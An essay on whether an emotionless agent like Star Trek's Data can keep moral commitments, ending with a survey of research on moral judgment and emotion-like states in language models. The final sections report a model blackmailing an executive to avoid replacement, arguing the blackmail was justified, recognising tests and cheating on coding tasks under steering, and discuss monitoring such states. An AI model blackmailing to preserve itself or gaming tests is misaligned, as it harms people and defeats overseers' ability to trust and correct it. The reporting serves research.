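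A stable disposition can also be pointless. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't enjoy it or think any good will come of it. His disposition explains why he turns on a particular radio, but it doesn't make doing so sensible. Quinn thinks the man lacks a belief that he is achieving something good, while Declan Smithies thinks he lacks a feeling of wanting to do it. Mogensen thinks either would make the action sensible. If so, Data's protection of the exocomps makes sense as long as he believes their lives are worth protecting.

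### What guilt and anger do

The economist Robert Frank thinks that emotions keep people to commitments they would otherwise drop. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) points out that although a blush can give a liar away, being known as a blusher can be a great advantage when you need people to trust you. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises the theory in Frank's later book, in which guilt restrains people when a cold calculation favours cheating, and anger makes them punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. The owner of the stolen bicycle might spend a week's wages pursuing the thief. She would lose by it, but thieves who expect her to do this will steal from somebody else.

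Guilt also makes up for short-sightedness. Suppose a shop assistant could take £30 from the till today but would lose her job for it next month. Losing the job now would matter to her as much as losing £50, but because the loss is a month away, it matters only as much as losing £20, so she takes the money. If she would also feel guilty at once, and would pay £15 to avoid that feeling, the guilt and the job loss together matter as much as losing £35, and she leaves the money alone. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, in *We Can Do This the Easy Way or the Hard Way*, think that people are short-sighted by nature, and that parents and schools train them to feel guilt or fear as soon as they give in to temptation.

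There is some experimental evidence that guilt works like this. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied how communication affects trust and cooperation, and recorded people's promises, lies and beliefs. The results were consistent with people trying to live up to others' expectations to avoid guilt. But a person who simply thinks she should keep her word would often behave the same way.

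If Data gives next month's losses their full weight, he doesn't need guilt to correct for short-sightedness. He compares £30 with £50 and leaves the money. The case is harder if nobody would ever find out. A selfish calculator would then take the money, though guilt might stop a human. But Data also wants other people not to come to harm, so he isn't a selfish calculator. Frank explains how self-interested creatures could become trustworthy, which leaves open whether a creature with other aims could become trustworthy in another way.

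Frank's theory also has a mathematical problem. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that he must be relying on a version of David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", which says roughly that a rational person will cooperate with others who are disposed to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them. The article calls the criticism of this idea devastating. An obvious difficulty is explaining why she should still cooperate once the others have done their part. Guilt might make a human cooperate anyway, but Data would need something else to make him keep the commitment.

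Emotion can also make people too steady. A reviewer of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books imagines refusing to buy a South African melon under apartheid, even after hearing an apparently convincing argument that the boycott won't help. His refusal may be admirable, and he might have a further reason for it, such as not wanting to profit from injustice. If he has none, he is behaving like the time lock. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, Frank's book opens with the bloody feud between two American families, the Hatfields and the McCoys, which shows how much harm such steadiness can do.

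Data cannot show that he is trustworthy by blushing. Semler suggests that a long record of good conduct, or openness about how an agent decides, could show it instead. She adds that feelings can also make people less reliable, because wrongdoing is sometimes very enjoyable, and that others can exploit our feelings to win trust they don't deserve. The crew have served with Data for years, which is probably better evidence of his trustworthiness than a blush would be.

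### Plans and resolutions

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intending to do something means having settled on it, not just strongly wanting it. A woman who intends to fly to Boston on Friday works out how to get to the airport, turns down a lunch in Chicago that day, and doesn't reconsider the trip unless something gives her reason to. Without such plans, people with limited time would have to decide everything afresh each morning, and nobody could coordinate with them. Semler cites Bratman for the point that if intending means having a plan, it is a matter of reasoning about means, not of feeling.

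Richard Holton applies a similar idea to temptation. He calls an intention a resolution if someone forms it to resist inclinations she expects to have. Suppose a smoker resolves in January to quit. At a party in March, one cigarette seems harmless, and by itself it nearly is. Holton thinks that temptation often changes what people judge to be best, as well as what they feel like doing. If the smoker reconsiders at the party, she will probably decide to smoke, so her resolution helps by keeping her from reconsidering there.

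Data may never crave anything, but his judgment could still shift at a bad moment, for instance if a skilful liar gave him ten seconds to decide. A policy of not reconsidering important decisions in a hurry when the person asking stands to gain would protect him, much as a resolution to quit protects a smoker from cravings.

Plans are morally neutral. Fajo plans carefully, and keeping to his plans makes him worse. Plans can keep Data committed to a moral verdict only after he has reached one. He also needs desires, because an agent with no aims has nothing to plan for.

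### One promise, kept twice

Suppose La Forge promises to spend five evenings coaching a young ensign for an exam she has already failed once. On the second day, a ship docks whose engine he has read about for years. Its crew will let him take it apart, but only in the evenings, and they leave on Friday.

He starts to think of excuses. The ensign is doing better than he expected, and somebody else could go over the last chapters with her. Then he pictures her waiting with her notes and feels guilty. The excuses now seem shabby and the engine less appealing, and he goes to coach her without having calculated what breaking his word would do to his reputation. But he felt guilty because he happened to think of her in time. If the visiting crew had talked to him about the engine all the way to their ship, he might not have remembered her until midnight. Guilt can also outlast the reason for it.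 If she fell ill and told him to go and enjoy the engine, he might still feel bad about going.

Suppose that Data makes the promise and is just as interested in the engine. When he promises, he forms a plan for all five evenings. He looks up the syllabus, finds a room and arranges to finish his reports in the afternoons. The invitation clashes with this plan, so he declines it without considering which he would prefer. He would think again if the ensign released him, if the exam were cancelled, or if somebody would come to serious harm unless he went elsewhere. An attractive invitation doesn't give him reason to think again, because he knew when he promised that something attractive might turn up, and the promise was meant to let the ensign count on him anyway.

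If a fire breaks out in the engine room on the third evening, Data leaves at once. A human in his place might feel guilty about the ensign and make it up to her later. Data can make it up to her without feeling guilty if he still thinks he owes her the session, because he then has a reason to explain where he went and find another evening.

Guilt and the feelings that go with it may work better in one respect, because nobody can list in advance everything that ought to make Data reconsider. By the fourth evening, the ensign may be answering every question correctly while her hands shake, because the coaching frightens her more than it helps. La Forge might feel uneasy before he could say why. Data would need a more general condition, such as reconsidering a promise whenever it no longer seems to serve its purpose, and he would still have to notice her shaking hands and connect them with the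 coaching.

### What settles an agent's basic norms

The plan sets out how Data can keep his promise but doesn't explain why promises matter. A Humean will say that reasoning can't explain this either. Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy and, when asked why, that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. Chains of moral reasons end in the same way. Data can infer from the exocomps' behaviour that they are alive, and from the norm against sacrificing living beings that Riker's plan is wrong, but he has to start from some norm. Hume thinks that humans get their starting point from sentiment. Without sentiment, it seems, nothing would determine which basic norms Data holds.

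One answer is that Data doesn't need a starting point, because his beliefs can support one another. He believes that he has a right to live, that being made of metal doesn't take that right away, and that the exocomps resemble him in the ways that matter. If he accepted Riker's plan, he would have to give up at least one of these beliefs, and perhaps also his view that he deserved to win his own hearing. This makes it hard to talk him out of his commitment. Unless a clever argument for the plan is stronger than all the beliefs that count against it, he should suspect the argument. He can also treat a terrible conclusion as a warning. A human led by a series of plausible steps to the conclusion that he should kill a prisoner might recoil in horror. Data can notice that he is surer that the killing would be wrong than he is of any of the steps, and look for the mistake.

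But coherence can keep almost anyone committed to their beliefs. A tyrant who thinks that only his own life matters may have perfectly consistent beliefs, and he will find it just as easy as Data does to suspect arguments against them. So coherence doesn't explain why Data has his beliefs and not the tyrant's. The obvious explanation is that Data's programming and his years among humans settled his norms, just as evolution and upbringing shape people's sentiments.

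The Humean may mean that nothing justifies Data's basic norms. In that case, sentiment needs a justification too. A Hatfield who warmly approves of revenge gets a basic norm from emotion, but it is a bad one. If emotions are evidence of what is valuable, as perceptualists think, then humans have support for their norms that Data can use only secondhand. Otherwise, Data's norms are about as well supported as a human's.

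Data can at least accept a basic norm, if Gibbard is right about what that involves. Mogensen quotes Gibbard's remark that the abilities required "fit a traditional conception of the faculty of reason".

### Whether a programmed morality can be Data's own

In "Descent", Lore's signal switches off Data's ethical program, and Data then tortures a friend. Data's earlier decency could still have been his own, even though it depended on the program, because everyone's character depends on some mechanism that could fail. If Phineas Gage really became crass when an iron rod went through his skull, nobody would infer that his earlier good manners had belonged to his frontal lobes and not to him. Data's commitment could also have been stable. A stable commitment has to survive temptation and pressure, but the signal removed the mechanism Data would have used to resist them.

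The rod injury was a crude accident, while Lore's interference was precise, deliberate and reversible, but these differences don't seem to affect whose morality it was. If surgeons could remove a patient's honesty by pressing one button and restore it by pressing another, we would say that they had taken her honesty away, which they could do only if it had been hers.

It matters more that somebody else may control the switch. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a man who decides by himself to do something, while another man stands by, ready to force him if he wavers. The second man never has to act, and Frankfurt argued that the first is fully responsible. Similarly, if Data's maker could reset him but never did, Data's conduct would still come from his own reasoning. The switch is a problem for people who rely on him, so they would be wise to guard it.

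Another difference is that a programmer chose Data's values for him. One condition Mogensen suggests for autonomy is that an agent's conduct must not depend on values that it can't shed and that it acquired through a process that bypassed its control over its own mind. The hatred that Lore transmitted clearly bypassed Data's control. The original program is different, because Data presumably had no mind to control before it ran. A small child is in a similar position when her parents teach her not to hit, and the rule later becomes hers partly because she could reject it.

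The question is whether Data could give up a programmed value if he found good reason to. If his arm locked whenever he tried to hurt anyone, the sceptic would be right that his inhibition against harming living beings was only a mechanism, like a time lock. "The Most Toys" suggests that it isn't one, since Data aims a weapon at Fajo despite the inhibition.

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) gives a similar answer about AI systems that pick up values in training. Education limits which ways of life people find appealing or even comprehensible, yet people can revise their values, sometimes with great effort, and an artificial agent might do so too. This is a good answer, but a programmer might have more control over an agent's values than parents have over a child's. The programmer might also choose what the agent counts as a good reason for changing its mind, so that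 it could revise its values only in directions the programmer had allowed. Parents try this too, but they usually fail because children have temperaments of their own and meet other people.

### Rawls's two moral powers

According to the political philosopher John Rawls, someone is a full and equal member of society if she has two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand, apply and act from fair principles. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, or an idea of what would make her life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an agent with no conscious experience could have both powers. They don't think any current AI system has them.

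For an agent without emotion, the hard part of the sense of justice seems to be acting *from* a principle and not merely in accordance with it. Rawls draws this distinction to exclude citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the trouble with these citizens is that they would stop as soon as circumstances changed, not that they lack warm feelings about justice. On this view, an agent acts from a principle if it would follow it in a wide range of circumstances, including those in which breaking it would benefit the agent. One could test an artificial agent by simulating votes in which it is first in the majority and then in the minority, although it might realise that it was being tested.

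The best objection is that someone can reliably conform to a principle without acting from it. A drinker whose wife keeps the only key to the drinks cabinet may stay sober whatever his mood, but he isn't acting from a resolution. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are vulnerable to this objection because their possible substitutes for human motivation include a monitor that intercepts an agent's bad proposals before it can act on them, which sounds a lot like the wife with the key. They also suggest that researchers could look inside a system to find out whether it acts from the principle. If they made this a requirement, they could exclude the drinker, but reliability would no longer be enough.

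A different problem is whether Data can have a conception of the good. If he has no feelings about anything, perhaps nothing can be good for him. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this worry rests on the idea that people are the authorities on their own good, so it would be perverse to use it against an agent that has told us what its good is. They mention an artist who cares about her work and not at all about her own happiness, and nobody would say that she has no conception of the good. But the artist can be happy or miserable even if she doesn't care which, whereas the critic doubts that Data has a good of his own to be an authority on.

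They also consider the objection that only sentient beings really understand, just as only sparkling wine from one region is champagne. An agent with the "sparkling wine" kind of understanding could still cooperate just as fairly. This is a good reason for a state not to deny Data a fair share of what he helps to produce, but a weaker reason to think that he understands why cruelty is wrong, because Rawls designed his account of persons to avoid disputed theories of the mind.

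### Autonomy without welfare

Mogensen argues for a similar conclusion but disagrees about what can be good for such an agent. He imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, makes reasonably accurate and coherent judgments about what is valuable, and acts on them. She knows enough about the world, and nobody has manipulated her into her values. Mogensen thinks this is enough to make her autonomous, and emotion is not among these conditions. But he also thinks something can be good for a person only if she responds to it with some feeling. On his view, if Artemis has no emotions, moods, pleasures or pains, nothing can benefit or harm her.

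Mogensen thinks people could still wrong her by interfering with her decisions. His example is secretly adding a little meat to a vegan housemate's stew because you are worried about her health. This is wrong even if it does her good, and even if she avoids meat for moral reasons and not for her own benefit. Respecting someone's commitments is therefore different from looking after her welfare.

If Mogensen is right, Data loses no welfare by keeping his promise to the ensign. Missing the engine frustrates one of his aims, but it isn't bad for him in the way it is for La Forge. Data therefore deserves less credit for making a sacrifice, though he still has to stick to his plan when it conflicts with something he wants.

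The most serious objection, which Mogensen raises himself, is that rationality may require consciousness. Someone who looks out at a white garden is justified in believing that it has snowed, and this seems to depend partly on how the garden looks to her. People with blindsight have no visual experience in part of their visual field. They can reliably detect objects there when prompted to guess, but they don't seem justified in believing that the objects are there. Mogensen is inclined to think that every basic belief needs support from some conscious state. If so, a Data who experienced nothing would have no justified beliefs and could not be autonomous. The argument about Artemis would then apply only to a Data who consciously sees and hears but has no emotions. The philosopher David Chalmers calls such beings Vulcans, after Spock's people.

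But blindsight is not a very close comparison. The patient has to be prompted to guess, while Data uses what his sensors detect in everything he does and knows how often they have been right. A patient who had checked a thousand of his guesses and found most of them right would have good reason to trust the next one. Mogensen could answer that the patient checked his guesses by consciously looking at the results, and that Data has never consciously looked at anything.

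Some theories of consciousness would make this dispute unnecessary. According to one that Mogensen discusses, a state is conscious if its content is available throughout the mind to guide reasoning and action. Data's plan for the five evenings has to be available in this way for him to decline the invitation, arrange his reports and leave for the fire. If this theory is true, he must have conscious experiences to keep the promise as described, but he could still lack emotions.

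## Emotion and moral judgment in today's AI systems

Data, who was built without emotions, learned about them by watching his crewmates. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns about them from text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing, which is full of people's anger, affection and shame. Working out whether a dismissed employee is furious or relieved helps the model predict how his letter continues. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, suggests that models represent people's emotions partly because doing so helps them make such predictions. In a second stage, called post-training, developers teach the model to write the responses of a helpful assistant.

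A model could therefore condemn what people condemn without having any emotion itself. *A moral Turing test* gave Joshua Greene's dilemmas to 30 people and to two early models, both versions of GPT-3.5. It reports that the models reproduced the human reluctance to sacrifice someone in a direct, personal way. If people refuse to push a man off a footbridge because it horrifies them, the models had picked up an effect of that horror from people's writing. They may also have memorized the usual answers, since people had discussed the footbridge dilemma online for years.

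### Agreement with people

AI models match people's ratings of how wrong an act is more closely than they predict people's reactions to it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) asked models and people about breaches of social norms. The closed models, whose developers keep their workings private, mostly gave ratings close to people's, though Claude did not. The open models, which anyone can download, rated the acts as more wrong than people did. People also reported some shame and guilt over what others had done, about 19 per cent for offenders close to them and 9 per cent for strangers. The models underestimated this shame and guilt and overestimated how eager people were to punish and intervene. So a system can learn roughly how wrong people think an act is without learning the emotions that go with that judgment.

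In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) compared many models with a nationally representative human sample, using Haidt's theory that morality rests on several foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models differed from people and from one another in which foundations they relied on, and the differences grew as the models became more capable.

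Even if a model's answers to moral questions always matched people's, it might not be making moral judgments, just as a pollster who correctly predicts every vote in a town need not have any political views. Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind argue in *Nature* that current tests fall short of proving moral competence, according to UAB, May's university. The answers may also have been in the training data. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) discusses earlier studies in which models applied rules much as people do, including when a rule's wording and purpose conflicted. One such rule banned shoes in a flat to keep the floor clean. But the test cases had been online before developers trained the models.

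Turiel's moral/conventional task would be an obvious test for a model, but it has the same problem, because psychologists have published his stories many times. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied the distinction by looking inside 14 small open models. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs differed morally, and others differed in manners, prudence, workmanship or reasoning. Five people who did not know the categories checked the pairs, and 227 passed. The researchers then tested particular attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied each head's output from the model's run on one phrase into its run on the other, and measured how much the model's answer changed.

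The heads that influenced the models' moral answers also influenced their answers on other kinds of judgment. They accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on the other kinds when the prompt contained the word "morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and for slightly less when it did not (0.90). Yet when Liga and colleagues tested whether the models could identify the kind of judgment each pair involved, the models favoured the human answer 81 to 92 per cent of the time. These results are compatible, because a model can use the same heads for different kinds of judgment and still distinguish between them.

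*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that a model's representations of moral categories such as care and fairness have more in common than those of comparable non-moral concepts. This need not conflict with the shared heads, because a model can contain information about morality that hardly affects its verdicts. Liga and colleagues found that in seven of eight models, removing or swapping the information about which standard applied weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by only 2 to 11 per cent.

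These models therefore distinguish morals from manners to some extent, and use largely the same internal mechanisms to judge both. This does not show that they make Turiel's distinction, because the phrases did not test whether mocking the child would still be judged wrong if a teacher allowed it.

### Whether the verdicts hold

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers are highly sensitive to changes as small as labeling the options (A) and (B) instead of Case 1 and Case 2. A person who thinks it wrong to push the man off the footbridge does not change her mind because the labels change. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments do not hold, because the way researchers presented the options had biased the results.

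The language of the question can also matter. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared ratings of the same scenarios in nine languages, including some scenarios about institutions that prey on or betray people. When a scenario only hinted at this behavior, the Danish and Japanese versions got markedly stricter ratings than the Hindi and Bengali ones. When the scenario made it explicit, the differences shrank to the level found in stories without institutions. This may be a smaller fault than it looks, because if a story is vague about whether an official is corrupt, readers in Copenhagen and Calcutta might also fill in different facts and then disagree more about those facts than about corruption.

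A model that ranks its values in a circle is harder to excuse. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five widely used models choices between targets, each of which violated a different moral principle. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, it can't be choosing by how bad each violation is. Even after allowing for some randomness, the paper found that the models' answers often fitted no consistent ranking, although human moral judgments have passed a test of this kind.

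Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, put nine models under social pressure. Each model answered a question with two options, then answered it again with a note claiming, without argument, that experts or most people favoured one of them. On factual questions, strong notes of this kind made the models give up a wrong answer 40.2 per cent of the time and a right one 31.8 per cent. On moral questions the figures were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent, so the models seemed to give in just as readily when the note favoured the wrong answer.

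Kim and Flanigan call this blindness to the direction of the pressure, but their figures have a more mundane explanation. Before any pressure, the models matched the official moral answers only 50.3 per cent of the time, when tossing a coin would have scored 50. If a model's answers are unrelated to the official ones, it is random which of them count as "right" or "wrong", and the model will abandon both kinds at the same rate however easily it gives way to pressure. The questions came from a collection called ETHICS. One group of items asks whether you are justified in expecting your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, or because his brother has died. It would be surprising if GPT-4o, one of the nine models, couldn't tell those apart, so there may have been a fault in how the study posed the questions.

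How often a model gives in is more informative than the symmetry. GPT-4o abandoned 13.1 per cent of its right moral answers, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2 per cent. All nine models are older, and these two differ so much that it would be unwise to guess how a newer one would do. Kim and Flanigan also cite Huang and colleagues' finding that persuasion changed models' moral decisions. A model that gives up two-thirds of its right answers because of a bare announcement is not weighing reasons. Changing one's mind is not a fault in itself, though, and a judge who learns about value from other people has some reason to listen when experts disagree.

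Consistency alone wouldn't show that a model holds a view, since a parking sign is consistent and holds none. We treated a verdict as Data's own based on whether he applied it to new cases, gave it up for good reasons and acted on it. Inconsistency is better evidence that a model lacks a view, but it may have another explanation. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research, reports Simmons's finding that models fit their moral justifications to the political identity that a prompt suggests. Perhaps a model writes a different character for each identity, and each character has steady opinions. It would then be hard to say which of those opinions, if any, are the model's.

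### Emotion words and disgust

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, looked directly for inherited emotional patterns. They took 4,678 contested situations from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and used a model to add an emotion to each. For example, a narrator who buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter feels joy in one version and remorse in the other. Seven models then rated how acceptable the conduct was, from 1 to 7.

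Most of the models became more lenient when the narrator had a positive emotion and stricter when he had a negative one. Ratings from Qwen-3-8B, a small model, shifted the most, by an average of 1.21 points up and 1.15 down. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash shifted much less. In a second set of 1,008 claims about what people deserve, the added emotions made models rank unreasonable claims above reasonable ones in up to 20 per cent of cases. Human raters showed no such systematic shifts.

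Saim and Jiang suggest that models absorbed these links from people whose own judgments were emotional. This explanation is odd if people don't show the effect. People may mention pride mostly when describing things they approve of, which could lead a model to link the two even though the word "pride" doesn't sway a careful reader. The models may also have treated the emotion as information about the act. They judged conduct more acceptable when it was paired with remorse, and people also think better of someone who is sorry. Some of the added phrases, such as "out of anger", supply a motive, which can matter morally.

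In any case, the emotion belonged to the narrator, and a judge can read about an emotion without feeling it. Wheatley and Haidt used hypnosis to make the people judging feel disgust. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which models were steered towards disgust while they assessed stories, including six from the hypnosis study. The models condemned the conduct more, but still condemned harmful acts more than harmless ones. In people, irrelevant disgust makes little difference to moral judgment on average. A model could have learned the effect from fiction in which disgusted characters condemn each other, or even from psychologists' reports that the effect exists.

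### Adding desperation

Sofroniew and colleagues searched for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most advanced models at the time. They had it write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion, and recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. To get a pattern for each emotion, called a vector, they averaged the activations from its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

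The emotion vectors respond to more than emotional words. If a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous alters how active the vectors are. In another case, a user asked the model to make a game with chance-based spending more engaging for young, low-income players who already spent heavily on it. The "angry" vector was active while the model processed the request, which it refused.

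A vector could be active without affecting the model's behaviour, so the researchers tested for an effect by adding vectors to the model's activations, which they call steering. They first had the model choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point gain would raise an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50 to about 77 per cent.

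Steering also changed what the model did in a moral test. The model played Alex, an AI assistant that reads a fictional company's emails and learns that another system is about to replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle 22 per cent of the time. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, and adding the same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero. The experiment used an earlier version of the model because the final one recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. The percentages therefore show how the vectors influence behaviour in this scenario, but are weak evidence of how often the released model would blackmail a real person.

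Suppressing the "nervous" vector also changed the model's moral reasoning. The model blackmailed Kyle more often and expressed few moral reservations, and in one run it argued that the blackmail was "ethically justified". This looks a little like Damasio's somatic markers, with a vector in place of the bodily signal. But the results don't establish that either more or less emotion makes a model behave better. Adding "calm" prevented blackmail while suppressing "nervous" encouraged it, although the two changes sound similar. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced it.

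### Objecting to blackmail and doing it anyway

Even without steering, the model typically expressed some concern about the ethics of blackmail in the runs where it blackmailed Kyle, so it can raise a moral objection and still act against it. In the runs where it left him alone, it typically concluded that blackmail would be inappropriate.

In a person, we might call this weakness of will. A father who decides not to read his daughter's diary, and then reads it, may have meant what he decided. The model's objections may instead be only what a thoughtful assistant would be expected to write at that point, with no influence on what it does next. To find out which is true, researchers would have to suppress the objections and see whether blackmail became more common. The "nervous" experiment comes close to this, but it may also have changed much else.

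*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, 2026) reports a related mismatch between moral reasoning and choice in 13 models. Kasat gave them six classic dilemmas and used other models to grade more than 600 answers on Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to acting on universal principles. Most adults reason at the fourth stage, but answers from models of every size fell overwhelmingly in the top two. Some models regularly chose an action that contradicted their own justification, which suggests that models can learn to sound like mature moral thinkers without learning to choose as such thinkers would.

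### Which Data a model resembles

On this evidence, a language model most resembles Data without feelings. The emotion vectors change what the model prefers and does, as functional emotions would. Sofroniew and colleagues use that term, and do not address whether models experience anything. The vectors could represent emotions and affect behavior without any feeling, just as a patient's chart can represent his pain and determine what the nurses do next without being in pain.

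The comparison can be disputed on several points. One is that human emotions last. The bicycle's owner stays angry while she reads a cheerful postcard, whereas the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. A model can look back at the earlier text and activate the same vector again, which may have the same effect. If it doesn't, the model has only moments of something like anger, and may be closer to Data without emotions.

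It is also unclear whose emotions they are, because the same vectors respond to the user's fear, a fictional character's and the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in a novel. On that comparison, the model is more like Data's writers than like Data. They could write him as grateful to Picard without feeling grateful themselves. But the model acts by playing the assistant, and an assistant with access to email can send a real blackmail message. The emotions the model represents for the assistant therefore affect what happens outside the story.

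Someone who doubts that models have desires could instead compare the model with the Enterprise's computer. The model picks one activity over another when asked, but it may want nothing between questions. Someone who thinks that models might be conscious will reject all three versions, since none of them feels anything. The experiments described here can't settle whether models feel anything, because they measure what a model does or what its activations represent.

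### Frank and Klincewicz on what to build

Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, argue that the task of building a machine that makes moral judgments depends on one's metaethics, or view of what moral judgments and moral facts are. If some moral facts hold regardless of what anyone thinks, a machine might work like a microscope and reveal wrongs that people had missed. If there are no such facts, it can only do what people do when they judge, which Frank and Klincewicz liken to a computer model that forecasts the weather.

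A language model is closer to the forecast, since it is first trained to predict human writing. Someone who believes in moral facts could still hope that it will turn out to be a microscope, but would have trouble checking because, as Frank and Klincewicz point out, we can only compare the machine's answers with our own considered views. The ETHICS questions have the same limitation, because the collection's makers decided which answers to label "right".

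They also ask which combination of views would be easiest to satisfy when building a machine. They choose the views that there are no moral facts, that moral judgments are beliefs, and that these beliefs need not motivate anyone. On those views, a machine that objected to blackmail and then committed it could still have judged it wrong, as a psychopath might. But it would have to believe that blackmail was wrong, and the evidence about relabelled options and circular rankings is a reason to doubt that the models in those studies had settled beliefs.

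If moral judgments always motivate, the blackmail test matters more. A model whose objections never affected its conduct would not be making moral judgments, but one that usually decides against blackmail and gives moral reasons might be making them and sometimes acting against them. If a moral judgment is an emotion in Prinz's sense, the model makes none, because it has no body whose changes it could perceive. A sentimentalist who accepts functional emotions might count the activity of the "angry" vector during the gambling request as a moral judgment, but would need to add a further condition, because the same vector is active when the model merely reads about an angry person.

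Frank and Klincewicz expected beliefs to be easier to build into an AI than emotions and desires, because the programming languages of the time already handled sentences and symbols. They called it a mystery what motivation could be for an AI. Language models have partly reversed that ranking. States that function in some ways like emotions emerged from training on text, without anyone programming them, while it has been difficult to get models to give the same verdict when a label changes. Frank and Klincewicz also found it difficult to say what it would take for a machine to feel fear or happiness, and the experiments with emotion vectors do not address that question.

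### Whether to build artificial emotion

Some researchers want to give machines emotions. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) surveys the dispute over this idea. It defines artificial emotion as emotional states that play a part in how a system represents things and makes decisions, without implying that the system feels them. It describes robots that become cautious as their batteries run down, although nobody programmed anxiety into them, because an empty battery would stop them from finishing their task.

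Supporters think emotion-like states would help a machine set priorities. One system that groups its memories by emotion as well as by meaning was more accurate than versions that ignored emotion, scoring 51.1 per cent against 46.1 on one dataset and 89.3 against 80.0 on another. A similar memory might help Data notice what matters among hundreds of details without feeling emotions, because a machine that recalled distressing events first might look for signs of distress. But nobody has shown that it would pick out the morally important details, some of which, such as an exocomp shutting itself down, distress no one.

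Critics reply that emotion is often irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a robot more personable when it apologised and showed emotion, but the work took significantly longer. Sherry Turkle warns that emotional robots offer "companionship without friendship" and may lead people to forget what human company is worth. Others fear that machines will use displays of emotion to influence people's values without their noticing. These objections are mostly to displaying emotion, which a machine could do without having any states that set its priorities. It could also have such states and never show them.

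But inner states can also do harm. In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user believed that his paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested that he was noticing coincidences. With the "loving" vector added, it told him he had a gift.

A third option is to build machines that reason about ethics without emotion. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan argue for developing machines that represent moral principles explicitly and apply them to new situations. The machines need not be conscious. Their simplest example is a car that, if it must hit someone, swerves into the lane with fewer pedestrians. A programmer could write that principle without including any emotion. Formosa and Ryan also allow machines that learn from many examples of human moral judgment. If those examples are ordinary human writing, the machines are likely to learn emotional patterns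 too.

Developers of language models, then, must decide what to do about the functional emotions that training produces, more than whether to add emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring a model's emotion vectors while it works and calling in a human when "desperate" or "angry" becomes very active. *how emotions affect llms*, from Luo Lab at Stanford, compares this to psychiatric monitoring. Reading the model's words would not be enough, because added desperation made it more likely to cheat on programming tests without showing any emotion in what it wrote.

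Training a model never to express distress could make this worse by teaching it to hide the state instead of removing it. Making it calm all the time isn't obviously safe either. The "calm" vector prevented blackmail, but it also made the model more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear, and a model that is never alarmed might not respond when something is badly wrong.
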